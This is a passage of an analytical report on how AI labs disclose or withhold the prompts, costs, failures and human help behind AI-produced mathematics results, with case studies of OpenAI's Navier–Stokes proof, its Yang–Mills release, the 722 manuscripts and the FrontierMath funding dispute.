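Naming an unreleased model reveals that it exists, and perhaps when customers can expect it. Labs seldom give this as a reason for withholding details, but PSI acted as if it mattered when it held back its Aaronson–Ambainis proof until the unnamed Anthropic model behind it was close to release. A small firm with early access to another company's model may also be less free to describe it than its developer is.

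Readers don't need a model's commercial name if the lab consistently uses a neutral label, such as "internal model A, version of September 1", and matches it to the product name on release. Readers could then tell whether two announcements came from the same system. The date matters because a lab may still be training the model while the model works on the problems, as OpenAI was during First Proof.

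An OpenAI researcher similarly told outsiders how the company's secret 2025 Olympiad model was related to a public one without explaining how either worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the model came from the same reinforcement learning system as the company's entry in a programming contest and its ChatGPT agent. Customers could already use the agent, which ran on an earlier version.

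### Races for priority

OpenAI has acknowledged racing. Hindustan Times reported that the company started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumor that its rival Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's announcement came hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released their own work on related equations, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Deane, a commenter on *A Modest Proposal* who met the pair soon afterwards, wrote that they had stayed up all Sunday night finishing their papers.

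The claim that labs omit documentation because they are in a hurry is an inference. Haste can explain why a paper is hard to read or omits earlier work, because fixing those problems takes people weeks. It is a poor explanation for missing prompts, running times and token counts, which a lab's computers can record during the run. A lab in a hurry could publish these records at once and promise the rest by a stated date.

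The pressure also affects academics. Peter Woit's *Getting Access* describes a recent physics workshop organized by theorists associated with OpenAI. Some panels were for academics only, he reports, because many participants feared that people connected to the labs would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. His account is partly hearsay, but if it is right, the labs' secrecy is making other researchers more secretive too.

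### Marketing

In Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, described the main labs as being in "a competition to the death" for investment, with mathematics as one way to attract it. Deane used the same motive to explain why OpenAI had not shared its prompts. He thinks the company wants to say its model solves problems the best mathematicians could not, so it won't admit that people guided the model.

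Anthropic has faced the same complaint. Another commenter on *A Modest Proposal*, who signed as AMM, accused Alpöge of not sharing the prompts or transcripts for several published results obtained with Claude, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

These comments establish a motive, but they don't show that either company concealed human help. According to a third commenter, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had received only the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had also disclosed human help in its First Proof submission, so it doesn't always hide such help. The prompts would be the best evidence either way.

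Wanting a better headline doesn't justify withholding anything. A lab might also lose less than it fears by describing how people helped the AI. Deane wrote that mathematicians would regard a proof of an outstanding conjecture by people and AI together as "a spectacular success".

### Security

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems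 to such standards in the first half of 2027.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy. If labs published a method of breaking encryption before other organizations had changed theirs, criminals could use it. The dates and cost of the search might also help an attacker judge whether a similar one was worth paying for. Even the news that a problem can be solved may prompt a search, as it did at OpenAI with Navier–Stokes.

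Readers can't check this result because they have neither a proof nor a precise statement of it, so they have to rely on people who have seen the findings. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a Financial Times interview in which Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. This is useful confirmation from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't establish what the search cost or how much experts helped. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing it.

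Anthropic had been more open in July about weaknesses that posed less danger. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other targets a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

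A sensible rule would be to publish unless real systems are at risk. That rule would not justify secrecy about a theorem on fluid flow. Even for the December findings, the companies could tell an auditor how many schemes they tested, the cost and how humans helped, then publish the details once the vulnerable systems have been replaced. Their statement doesn't give a date for publishing the methods.

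### Uncertain correctness and the release of October 26

OpenAI announced three results on October 26, 2026, and released each in a different way. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study the results, and it followed their advice on what to publish:

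- **Mathematics.** OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture about turning a needle in a small space. Anyone could then try to explain it.
- **Computer science.** OpenAI published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain problems are too hard for any algorithm to solve quickly. A group including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to write an explanation.
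- **Physics.** OpenAI gave a 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who would decide whether to publish it.

The physics manuscript concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians want a proof that it is mathematically sound. Solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems requires that proof and a proof of the *mass gap*, which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part, that the theory exists. It also claimed results about two related theories, one of which it called a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles.

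In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit quotes OpenAI's reason for the initial delay. The company's models had produced a Yang–Mills proof by September 9, but the work was so long and complex that OpenAI waited for a Lean version, which it finished on October 16. Hindustan Times reported a further reason from the physicists, who told people they wanted to be "convinced that it is correct" before releasing the manuscript. In a later statement, they said they had neither expected nor asked for the claim and thought they were responsible for checking it before distributing it.

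This approach is defensible partly because few people can judge such a manuscript, and a faulty one could waste months of their time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's collection from earlier that month had been withdrawn by October 16. The physicists were also fairly independent. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that members of the groups were unpaid, signed no confidentiality agreements and could publish their own conclusions. OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries.

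The main objection is that OpenAI announced the result before outsiders could examine it. AGMAI called for the immediate release of the details. The physicists compared their caution to moderating papers on a preprint server, but a commenter on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* thought the comparison misleading. He wrote that a closer one would be moderators who post the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withhold the papers.

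On November 10 the physicists said they were satisfied that the Lean theorem matched the existence half of the prize problem. They published the Lean code, about a million lines, but still withheld the manuscript, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Withholding it was hard to defend because within hours other groups began using AI agents to derive written versions from the public code, as Woit points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The physicists released the manuscript about a month after the announcement, citing the controversy.

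Once the Lean code was public, Woit argued that OpenAI had overstated the Yang–Mills result. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five physicists, wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, and it explicitly excludes existence proofs that rely on *compactness* alone. Such a proof starts with approximate versions of the theory, for example on finer and finer grids, and shows that some sequence of them approaches a limit. It may establish little about that limit, which could be a theory whose particles don't interact. Woit believes OpenAI proved only this weak kind of existence. The committee disagreed, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone".

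This dispute is about whether the formal theorem expresses what the prize problem requires, which Lean can't settle. Physicists and mathematicians could have started arguing about this question on October 26 if OpenAI had published the theorem's exact statement.

The claim about the Standard Model drew stronger criticism. Woit found that the manuscript's theory has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model that accounts for the masses of many particles. He concluded that it had nothing to do with the Standard Model. For a month, outsiders couldn't raise this objection with confidence because they didn't know which theory OpenAI meant.

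Releasing everything at once has drawbacks too. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory, including a manuscript of about 1,000 pages on a three-dimensional version. They also said they had a four-dimensional existence proof, but Woit dismissed it as tens of thousands of unchecked pages in a useless form. Still, outsiders could ignore those pages or try to use them, and they could do neither with OpenAI's manuscript.

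Doubts about correctness can justify holding back a manuscript, as long as the lab also holds back the announcement. A lab that wants to announce early should publish the exact theorem and label the proof as unchecked. Doubts about correctness don't justify withholding the prompts, the cost or the number of attempts, since those facts are the same whether or not the proof is right.

### Intermediate arrangements

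A lab that can't publish a full record can still publish a summary. OpenAI summarized the model's chain of thought for ten of the results it released on October 6. These summaries keep most of the raw reasoning private and can show where the main idea appeared. However, like the abridged chain of thought for the unit distance disproof, they may leave out a hint from a mathematician. Summaries are more reliable for simple facts, such as the number of problems tried, because an omission there would make the summary false rather than just selective.

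*Delayed release* works best when a lab sets a date or condition in advance. For example, a lab that promises to publish its prompts when the model goes on sale protects the unreleased model and gives readers a promise they can hold it to. Without such a commitment, the lab can delay indefinitely.

A *dated sealed record* lets a lab prove later that it had a document on a certain day, without showing the document at the time. The lab runs the file through a *hash function*, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even a comma would produce a different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly make another file that matches the original string. When the lab releases the file, anyone can run the function again and compare the results. If outsiders might guess the contents, the lab should add random text to the file before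 running the function, so that they can't test their guesses against the published string.

Sealed records would reduce the pressure to publish quickly, because a lab or a mathematician could establish the date of a proof and then take a month to write it up. They would also let a lab fix its list of problems in advance and keep it private until the runs are over.

A seal doesn't show that a document is honest or complete. A lab could seal 50 lists and open only the most flattering one. To prevent this, the lab could deposit its seals with an outside body that publishes how many it has received. Sealed drafts from both sides of the Navier–Stokes dispute would have shown what each side had written by a given date, but not whether an idea had passed between them.

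*Confidential access* lets an outsider inspect the private record and publish conclusions about it. OpenAI began a safety assessment program of this kind on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and versions of the model saved during training, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

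The terms address the worry that OpenAI will suppress bad news. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

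The same arrangement would work for mathematical claims. An auditor with access to the logs could confirm that a prompt contained no hint, count the failed attempts and compare a published summary with the raw chain of thought, all without revealing the prompt or the reasoning. This would take far less work than Apollo's assessment, which takes six people four months. It would also give readers an outside check on the method as well as the answers, which the president of the International Mathematical Olympiad said in 2025 that the Olympiad could not provide.

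## Reaching a judgement when details are missing

Few announcements come with a full record or an auditor's report, so readers usually have to judge them with some facts missing. They can still accept the conclusions that don't depend on those facts, and withhold judgement on the rest.

### Five conclusions

The table lists five conclusions a reader might draw, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

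| | Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What blocks it if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theorem is true | A checked proof of the exact statement | The proof or the statement |
| 2 | Some system, with unknown help, produced the proof once | Original outputs, or a credible account from the people who ran the system | Any evidence of where the proof came from |
| 3 | The named system can do it at a known cost | The model, scaffold and settings; all spending on the problem, including failed attempts | The system's identity or the cost |
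| 4 | The system succeeds at a known rate on a defined class of problems | Every problem tried, how the lab chose them and how each attempt ended | The failures or the method of selection |
| 5 | It does so without human mathematical input | The prompts and a record of what people did | The prompts or the record |

The third conclusion is the first that makes a claim about capability. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results of October 6, 2026 to an unnamed "internal frontier model", so a reader can accept every proof in that release without knowing which system could produce them again.

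A single success gives only a rough idea of the cost. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, so someone repeating the work could budget for it with some confidence. Astra also disproved problem 1 twice in four attempts, but one success cost $405 and the other $1,384. The repeats also make it unlikely that the model was reciting one memorized proof of problem 74, because on a first look the six disproofs appear to contain three distinct arguments.

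If a lab publishes its prompts and unedited outputs for one proof, readers can conclude that the system found that proof without mathematical help from people, but they can't tell how often it could find others. Missing information about training data doesn't rule out any of the conclusions, but it narrows the fourth. Readers can then say only that the system solves problems whose solutions, or closely related ones, may already be in print.

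A verified proof is not enough to establish a capability, because it supplies only the first row of evidence in the table. Non-disclosure doesn't refute the capability either, since a lab that hides its costs may still have a capable system. Epoch AI describes results like the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. That is a fair reading, because one example is enough to show that something is possible, whatever it cost.

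### What silence shows

Economists have studied a similar problem, where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is concealing something, they assume the worst, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument. Economists call the process *unraveling*, because one seller after another finds that he is no longer better off staying silent.

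Suppose four labs have systems that solve 50, 20, 5 and 1 percent of some class of problems. Readers know these four rates but not which lab has which. If no lab publishes its rate, readers expect the average, 19 percent, from each. The best lab therefore gains by publishing its 50 percent. Readers now expect about 9 percent from the other three, so the lab with 20 percent publishes too. The last two average 3 percent, so the lab with 5 percent also gains by publishing. Only the worst lab stays silent, and readers can work out its rate.

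The argument that a lab must have a bad record if it doesn't report its failures depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence that sellers often stay silent in practice. If disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality will disclose. Buyers may not notice that anything is missing. A seller with a good figure today may fear having to publish a worse one later. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds that a firm may not know what its audience wants to hear. A lab might reasonably wonder whether a huge computing bill would impress investors or put off customers.

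Labs also keep secrets for commercial and security reasons that have little to do with whether a fact is flattering. Some may never have counted their failures, and outsiders may be unable to tell them from labs hiding an embarrassing count. Milgrom acknowledges that his result holds only if buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify that a lab's list of failures is complete.

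In a second version of Milgrom's model, which fits announcements better, buyers can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Buyers then assume that whatever he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported. When a lab selects ten results to announce, readers can likewise assume that its other results are no more impressive than the weakest of the ten.

Labs can have other reasons for secrecy, so silence is only partial evidence that an undisclosed fact is unfavorable. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the fact is favorable, for instance that the system solved at least a tenth of the problems the lab tried. Suppose also that labs disclose such facts in 80 percent of favorable cases and 20 percent of unfavorable ones. Among 200 labs split evenly between good and bad news, 20 with good news and 80 with bad news would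 stay silent. Silence therefore lowers the probability that the fact is favorable from 50 to 20 percent.

Now suppose that half of all labs never disclose this kind of fact, whether it is good or bad, and the rest behave as before. Of the 100 labs with good news, 50 are silent by policy and 10 by choice. Of the 100 with bad news, 50 are silent by policy and 40 by choice. The chance that a silent lab has good news is then 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. Silence still lowers the reader's estimate, but by only 10 percentage points instead of 30.

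Several omissions may be no stronger evidence than one if some labs have a policy of secrecy. Suppose an announcement leaves out three facts, which are either all favorable or all unfavorable, and that labs without such a policy decide separately whether to disclose each one. If no lab had such a policy, silence on all three would lower the probability that they are favorable to about 1.5 percent. If half of labs never disclose, the probability is 40 percent, the same as after a single omission, because a lab that leaves out everything probably always does.

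A lab's history helps readers decide which case is closer to the truth. Google DeepMind published its failures for both AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia, so omitting them from a similar announcement would be more suspicious than the same omission by a lab that has never published its failures. Even then, a 20 percent chance of good news is far from a refutation.

### Reasoning with bounds

Readers can sometimes avoid estimating these probabilities. They can work out what they would conclude under the most and least favorable plausible values of a missing fact. If both values lead to the same conclusion, readers don't need the fact.

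Suppose a lab announces proofs of five open Erdős problems. It reports that it spent $300 on every problem it tried, but not how many it tried. In the best case, it tried only those five. For the worst case, we can assume it tried all 652 problems open in Bloom's catalogue in August 2026, which would have cost $195,600. Counting failed attempts, the average cost per proof was therefore between $300 and about $39,000.

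A foundation willing to pay $50,000 per proof can conclude that the system is worth running on a similar collection of problems, since even the worst case is within its budget. But without the number that the lab left out, a mathematician with one problem and $300 can conclude almost nothing, because her chance of success could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

The method also works when a lab hasn't disclosed how much humans helped. In the least favorable case, a mathematician supplied the main idea. That possibility matters a great deal to someone forecasting when AI will do research unsupervised, but it may not matter to an expert who wants a research assistant, since she can supply ideas herself.

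The extremes need some basis, such as the size of a catalogue, the age of the model or the computing power the lab could afford. Even a vague remark can narrow them. After the ten Astra results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown's remark rules out ten successes in ten tries, but not ten in a thousand.

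Adamczewski and Bloom used a bound to correct for a pricing error in their own experiment. They had first priced Astra's runs at Sol's rates, so the runs that their software stopped at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. They reasoned that a run that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300, so they only had to recheck the successes. They acknowledge that this reasoning is weakened because the software also gave Astra the wrong figure for its remaining budget, and the model might have paced itself differently with the right one.

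Astra's final score, 2 out of 68, is best read as a lower bound on its mathematical ability at a budget of $300, because the test accepts only Lean proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the unit distance disproof took 18 pages of ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Astra may have found other arguments that it couldn't formalize within that budget.

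### Later releases and replication

Once a lab releases its model, outsiders can measure the cost and success rate themselves. They should use new problems, because the published proofs may be in the released version's training data. They also need to know whether the released model is the one that produced the proofs. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier.

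Before the release, outsiders can try public models on the same problem. Mowshowitz reports that after OpenAI announced Astra's proof, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that non-sofic groups exist. This makes it more believable that Astra could have found its proof without an elaborate scaffold or an expert's hint, but it can't show that OpenAI's run used neither.

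People who repeat a result also have an advantage over the lab that got it first, because they know that AI can solve the problem and often know which way the answer goes. OpenAI had to find the ten solvable problems among those it tried, while everybody else could start from its list. A public model's success rate on those ten would therefore be a poor predictor of its chances on an arbitrary open problem. If the chat interface can search the web, the model may find the published proof. Failed replications are weak evidence too, since the unreleased model may be stronger.

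### Independent tests

An independent tester can record the failures and control how much people help. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, supports a claim about how often Astra solves difficult Erdős problems in Lean, without human help, for $300. Astra solved two out of 68, and Epoch AI calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". The third batch of First Proof supports a similar claim about an easier class, problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven out of ten of those, which doesn't contradict its lower score on the harder Erdős problems.

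Epoch's other list of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but not how reliably it solves such problems. Epoch rates each problem's importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", and retires it once someone solves it, but doesn't give each AI system a percentage score. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits the first AI solution to two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. It settled a conjecture in the lowest category that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and been unable to resolve.

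Epoch doesn't provide a full count of failures either. According to its change log, it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the website in June 2026. Companies that buy access to the checking programs have to tell Epoch about any success, but that condition doesn't cover failures.

When Epoch AI launched the list, it published in *FrontierMath* the reasons it might later discount a solution. People might have done the conceptual part, or an overlooked paper might already contain most of the answer. A company might have used a supercomputer where mathematicians had expected to need an idea. The checking program might accept something that misses the point of the problem. Publishing these caveats in advance made it harder to accuse Epoch of changing the standard after an AI success.

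The caveat about human help soon mattered. In August 2026 a team found a polynomial whose roots have a pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M₂₃. Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans, because one team member had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A day later it provisionally marked another problem as solved by AI: finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. An Anthropic researcher had credited three people and Claude.

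In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories, whereas its old policy counted them as human. A reader comparing totals from different months should therefore check which rule applied. Epoch also relies heavily on solvers' own accounts of who did what, so even this independent test depends on their disclosure to establish whether people supplied any of the mathematics in solutions found outside its own runs.

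### The FrontierMath funding case

Testers can have undisclosed ties to the labs they test, as Epoch did with the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with known answers, nearly all of them unpublished. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024, that o3 had scored just over 25 percent, while earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. A new version of the benchmark's paper, posted the same day, included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

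In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch had required contributors to sign confidentiality agreements, but many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work. OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions, though many people had assumed that no AI company could.

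Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Commenters pointed out that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and developing the ones that score best. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

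Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which Epoch was still preparing. At that point, OpenAI had measured the 25 percent score itself, on a test whose answers it held. Nobody had shown that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

Epoch then changed several things:

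- It set about completing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains.
- It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to publish the same information.
- For a harder set of problems added later, it withheld both questions and solutions for 20 of the 48 it used for testing, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI has the other 28, so a model that did much better on those would raise suspicion.
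- Epoch alone owns the newer Open Problems list, which has funding from Schmidt Sciences.

The test still had errors after its funding was disclosed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the main set and 88 percent on the harder one that month, in Epoch's own runs. OpenAI is the only company with privileged access to any of the problems, so its arrangement can't explain Fable's scores. Those scores show that AI can solve problems like these, but not whether o3 earned its 25 percent fairly in 2024.

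## Three announcements of 2026 judged step by step

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and then a collection of 722 manuscripts, and a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. All three releases contain mathematics that Lean has checked, but they differ greatly in how much they reveal about the method.

| | Navier–Stokes | 722 manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
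|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Disclosed: paper and Lean files | Partly: all the papers, Lean for about 42% of main results | Disclosed in Lean; no readable version |
| Model | Partly: unnamed, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | Partly: unnamed, apparently the same one | Partly: Claude, version not given |
| Scaffold | Partly: groups of agents and their tools | Partly: one agent for nearly every paper | Withheld |
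| Compute | Disclosed in tokens and hours; cost only as "millions" | Partly: one average | Withheld |
| Failed problems | Partly: other targets, few outcomes | Partly: number of problems posed, no list | Withheld |
| Training data | Partly: a statement about user data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Prompts | Withheld from the public | Withheld | Withheld |
| What people did | Partly | Partly | Partly |

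### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The result claim holds. Lean accepts the proof that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force, although parts of the written paper don't match the Lean files.

The force is the hard part. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, the equations can be rearranged to give the force f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

The terms on the right describe acceleration, the fluid carrying itself along, pressure and friction. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force it would need from this formula, but that force will normally blow up too. OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. The terms in the formula grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

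OpenAI only partly identifies the system. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had been training since August 28. They could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and send messages to other agents in their group. OpenAI didn't name the model, publish the software that coordinated the agents, or mention any verifier that checked drafts during the search.

Its figures for computing are unusually detailed. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages across all the problems they tried. Executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same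 rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. Both estimates leave out the text the agents read, and the internal model may be more expensive to run than Astra.

The larger figure is the better estimate of what such a success requires, because OpenAI first ran agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and concentrated on Navier–Stokes only when it began to look promising.

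OpenAI's post also reveals several decisions that its staff made:

1. They started on September 1 because of a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved.
2. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up.
3. They added some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can.
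4. After seeing the Euler proof, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.
5. They put the Euler proof into those agents' prompts.
6. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run.
7. They used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, then prompted the agents with them. The group that found the proof got help of this kind.

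Acting on the rumor and changing the model added no mathematics to the run. Telling some groups to look for blowup could have been a strong hint, since many mathematicians would not have known whether blowup was the answer. But OpenAI covered all the official versions of the problem, so this guidance required more computing rather than insight. Moving agents after the Euler proof took some judgment, but not much, because Euler is the same problem with one term removed.

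The merging of insights is harder to assess. OpenAI writes that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If Codex chose the insights without help, this step was part of the scaffold, and a later user could use it too. If a mathematician selected the good ones, the run depended on expert steering.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem for about a year in a personal capacity. They used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which looks for blowup by choosing the outside force. On August 15 they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, Scientific American reported. They had not solved Navier–Stokes. But when Alpöge tweeted "Augustus Mirabilis" on August 31, people at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium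 Prize problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and OpenAI launched its agents the next day.

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. When OpenAI told him on September 6 that it had a proof of blowup with a smooth force, he was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else who was taking that route. He says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given its model the problem statement. He says he learned only during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem and had given the model easier problems first. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer.

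Buckmaster also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it contacted the pair after finishing its own proof because it believed they had one too. It offered to release the results together, recognize their priority and show them all its prompts. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler theorem, unlike theirs, needs no outside force.

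However, OpenAI says it is unlikely but "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models. De-identification removes a user's name from a draft but leaves the mathematics, so it protects the user's privacy but not their claim to have found a result first. OpenAI later issued a firmer denial, reported by Live Science, that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could have influenced the model. If that is right, the model can't have learned the August breakthrough from his sessions, though it might still have learned from earlier drafts.

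Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. Its Euler theorem uses zero force, while the pair's uses a smooth force. Zero force is smooth, so OpenAI's theorem is stronger, and the agents can't simply have copied the pair's. The official problem statement also allows a smooth force, so a lab that assigned agents to every version would have tried that route without a tip. But neither point shows where the model learned its techniques.

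Accounts of what Buckmaster alleged also differ. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he and Alpöge accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, but Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

The two sides disagree more about data than about human help. OpenAI's post confirms much of what Buckmaster says he learned on the call, including the easier problems and the team's part in the run. He says he first heard that the model had received only the problem statement, but that description doesn't fit a group that worked from an Euler proof and other groups' insights.

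The evidence supports the conclusion that about 10,000 agents running an unnamed OpenAI model produced a correct proof once, for several million dollars, while staff decided where to direct them. Learning what the prompts to the winning group contained could change this conclusion the most. If they contained only the agents' own results, the run would come close to showing that the system can solve a problem like this without mathematical input from people, but if someone at OpenAI added an idea, the proof was a collaboration between people and the system.

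### The 722 manuscripts of October 6

The October release came out of an internal evaluation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded its tests because its models had saturated the existing mathematics benchmarks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

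OpenAI calls the system only an "internal frontier model", but that phrase links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so it is apparently the same model, perhaps at a later stage of training. The conditions were very different from those for the Navier–Stokes result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

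If this description is accurate, the October papers are better evidence of what one copy of the model can do than the Navier–Stokes proof is. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the description as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

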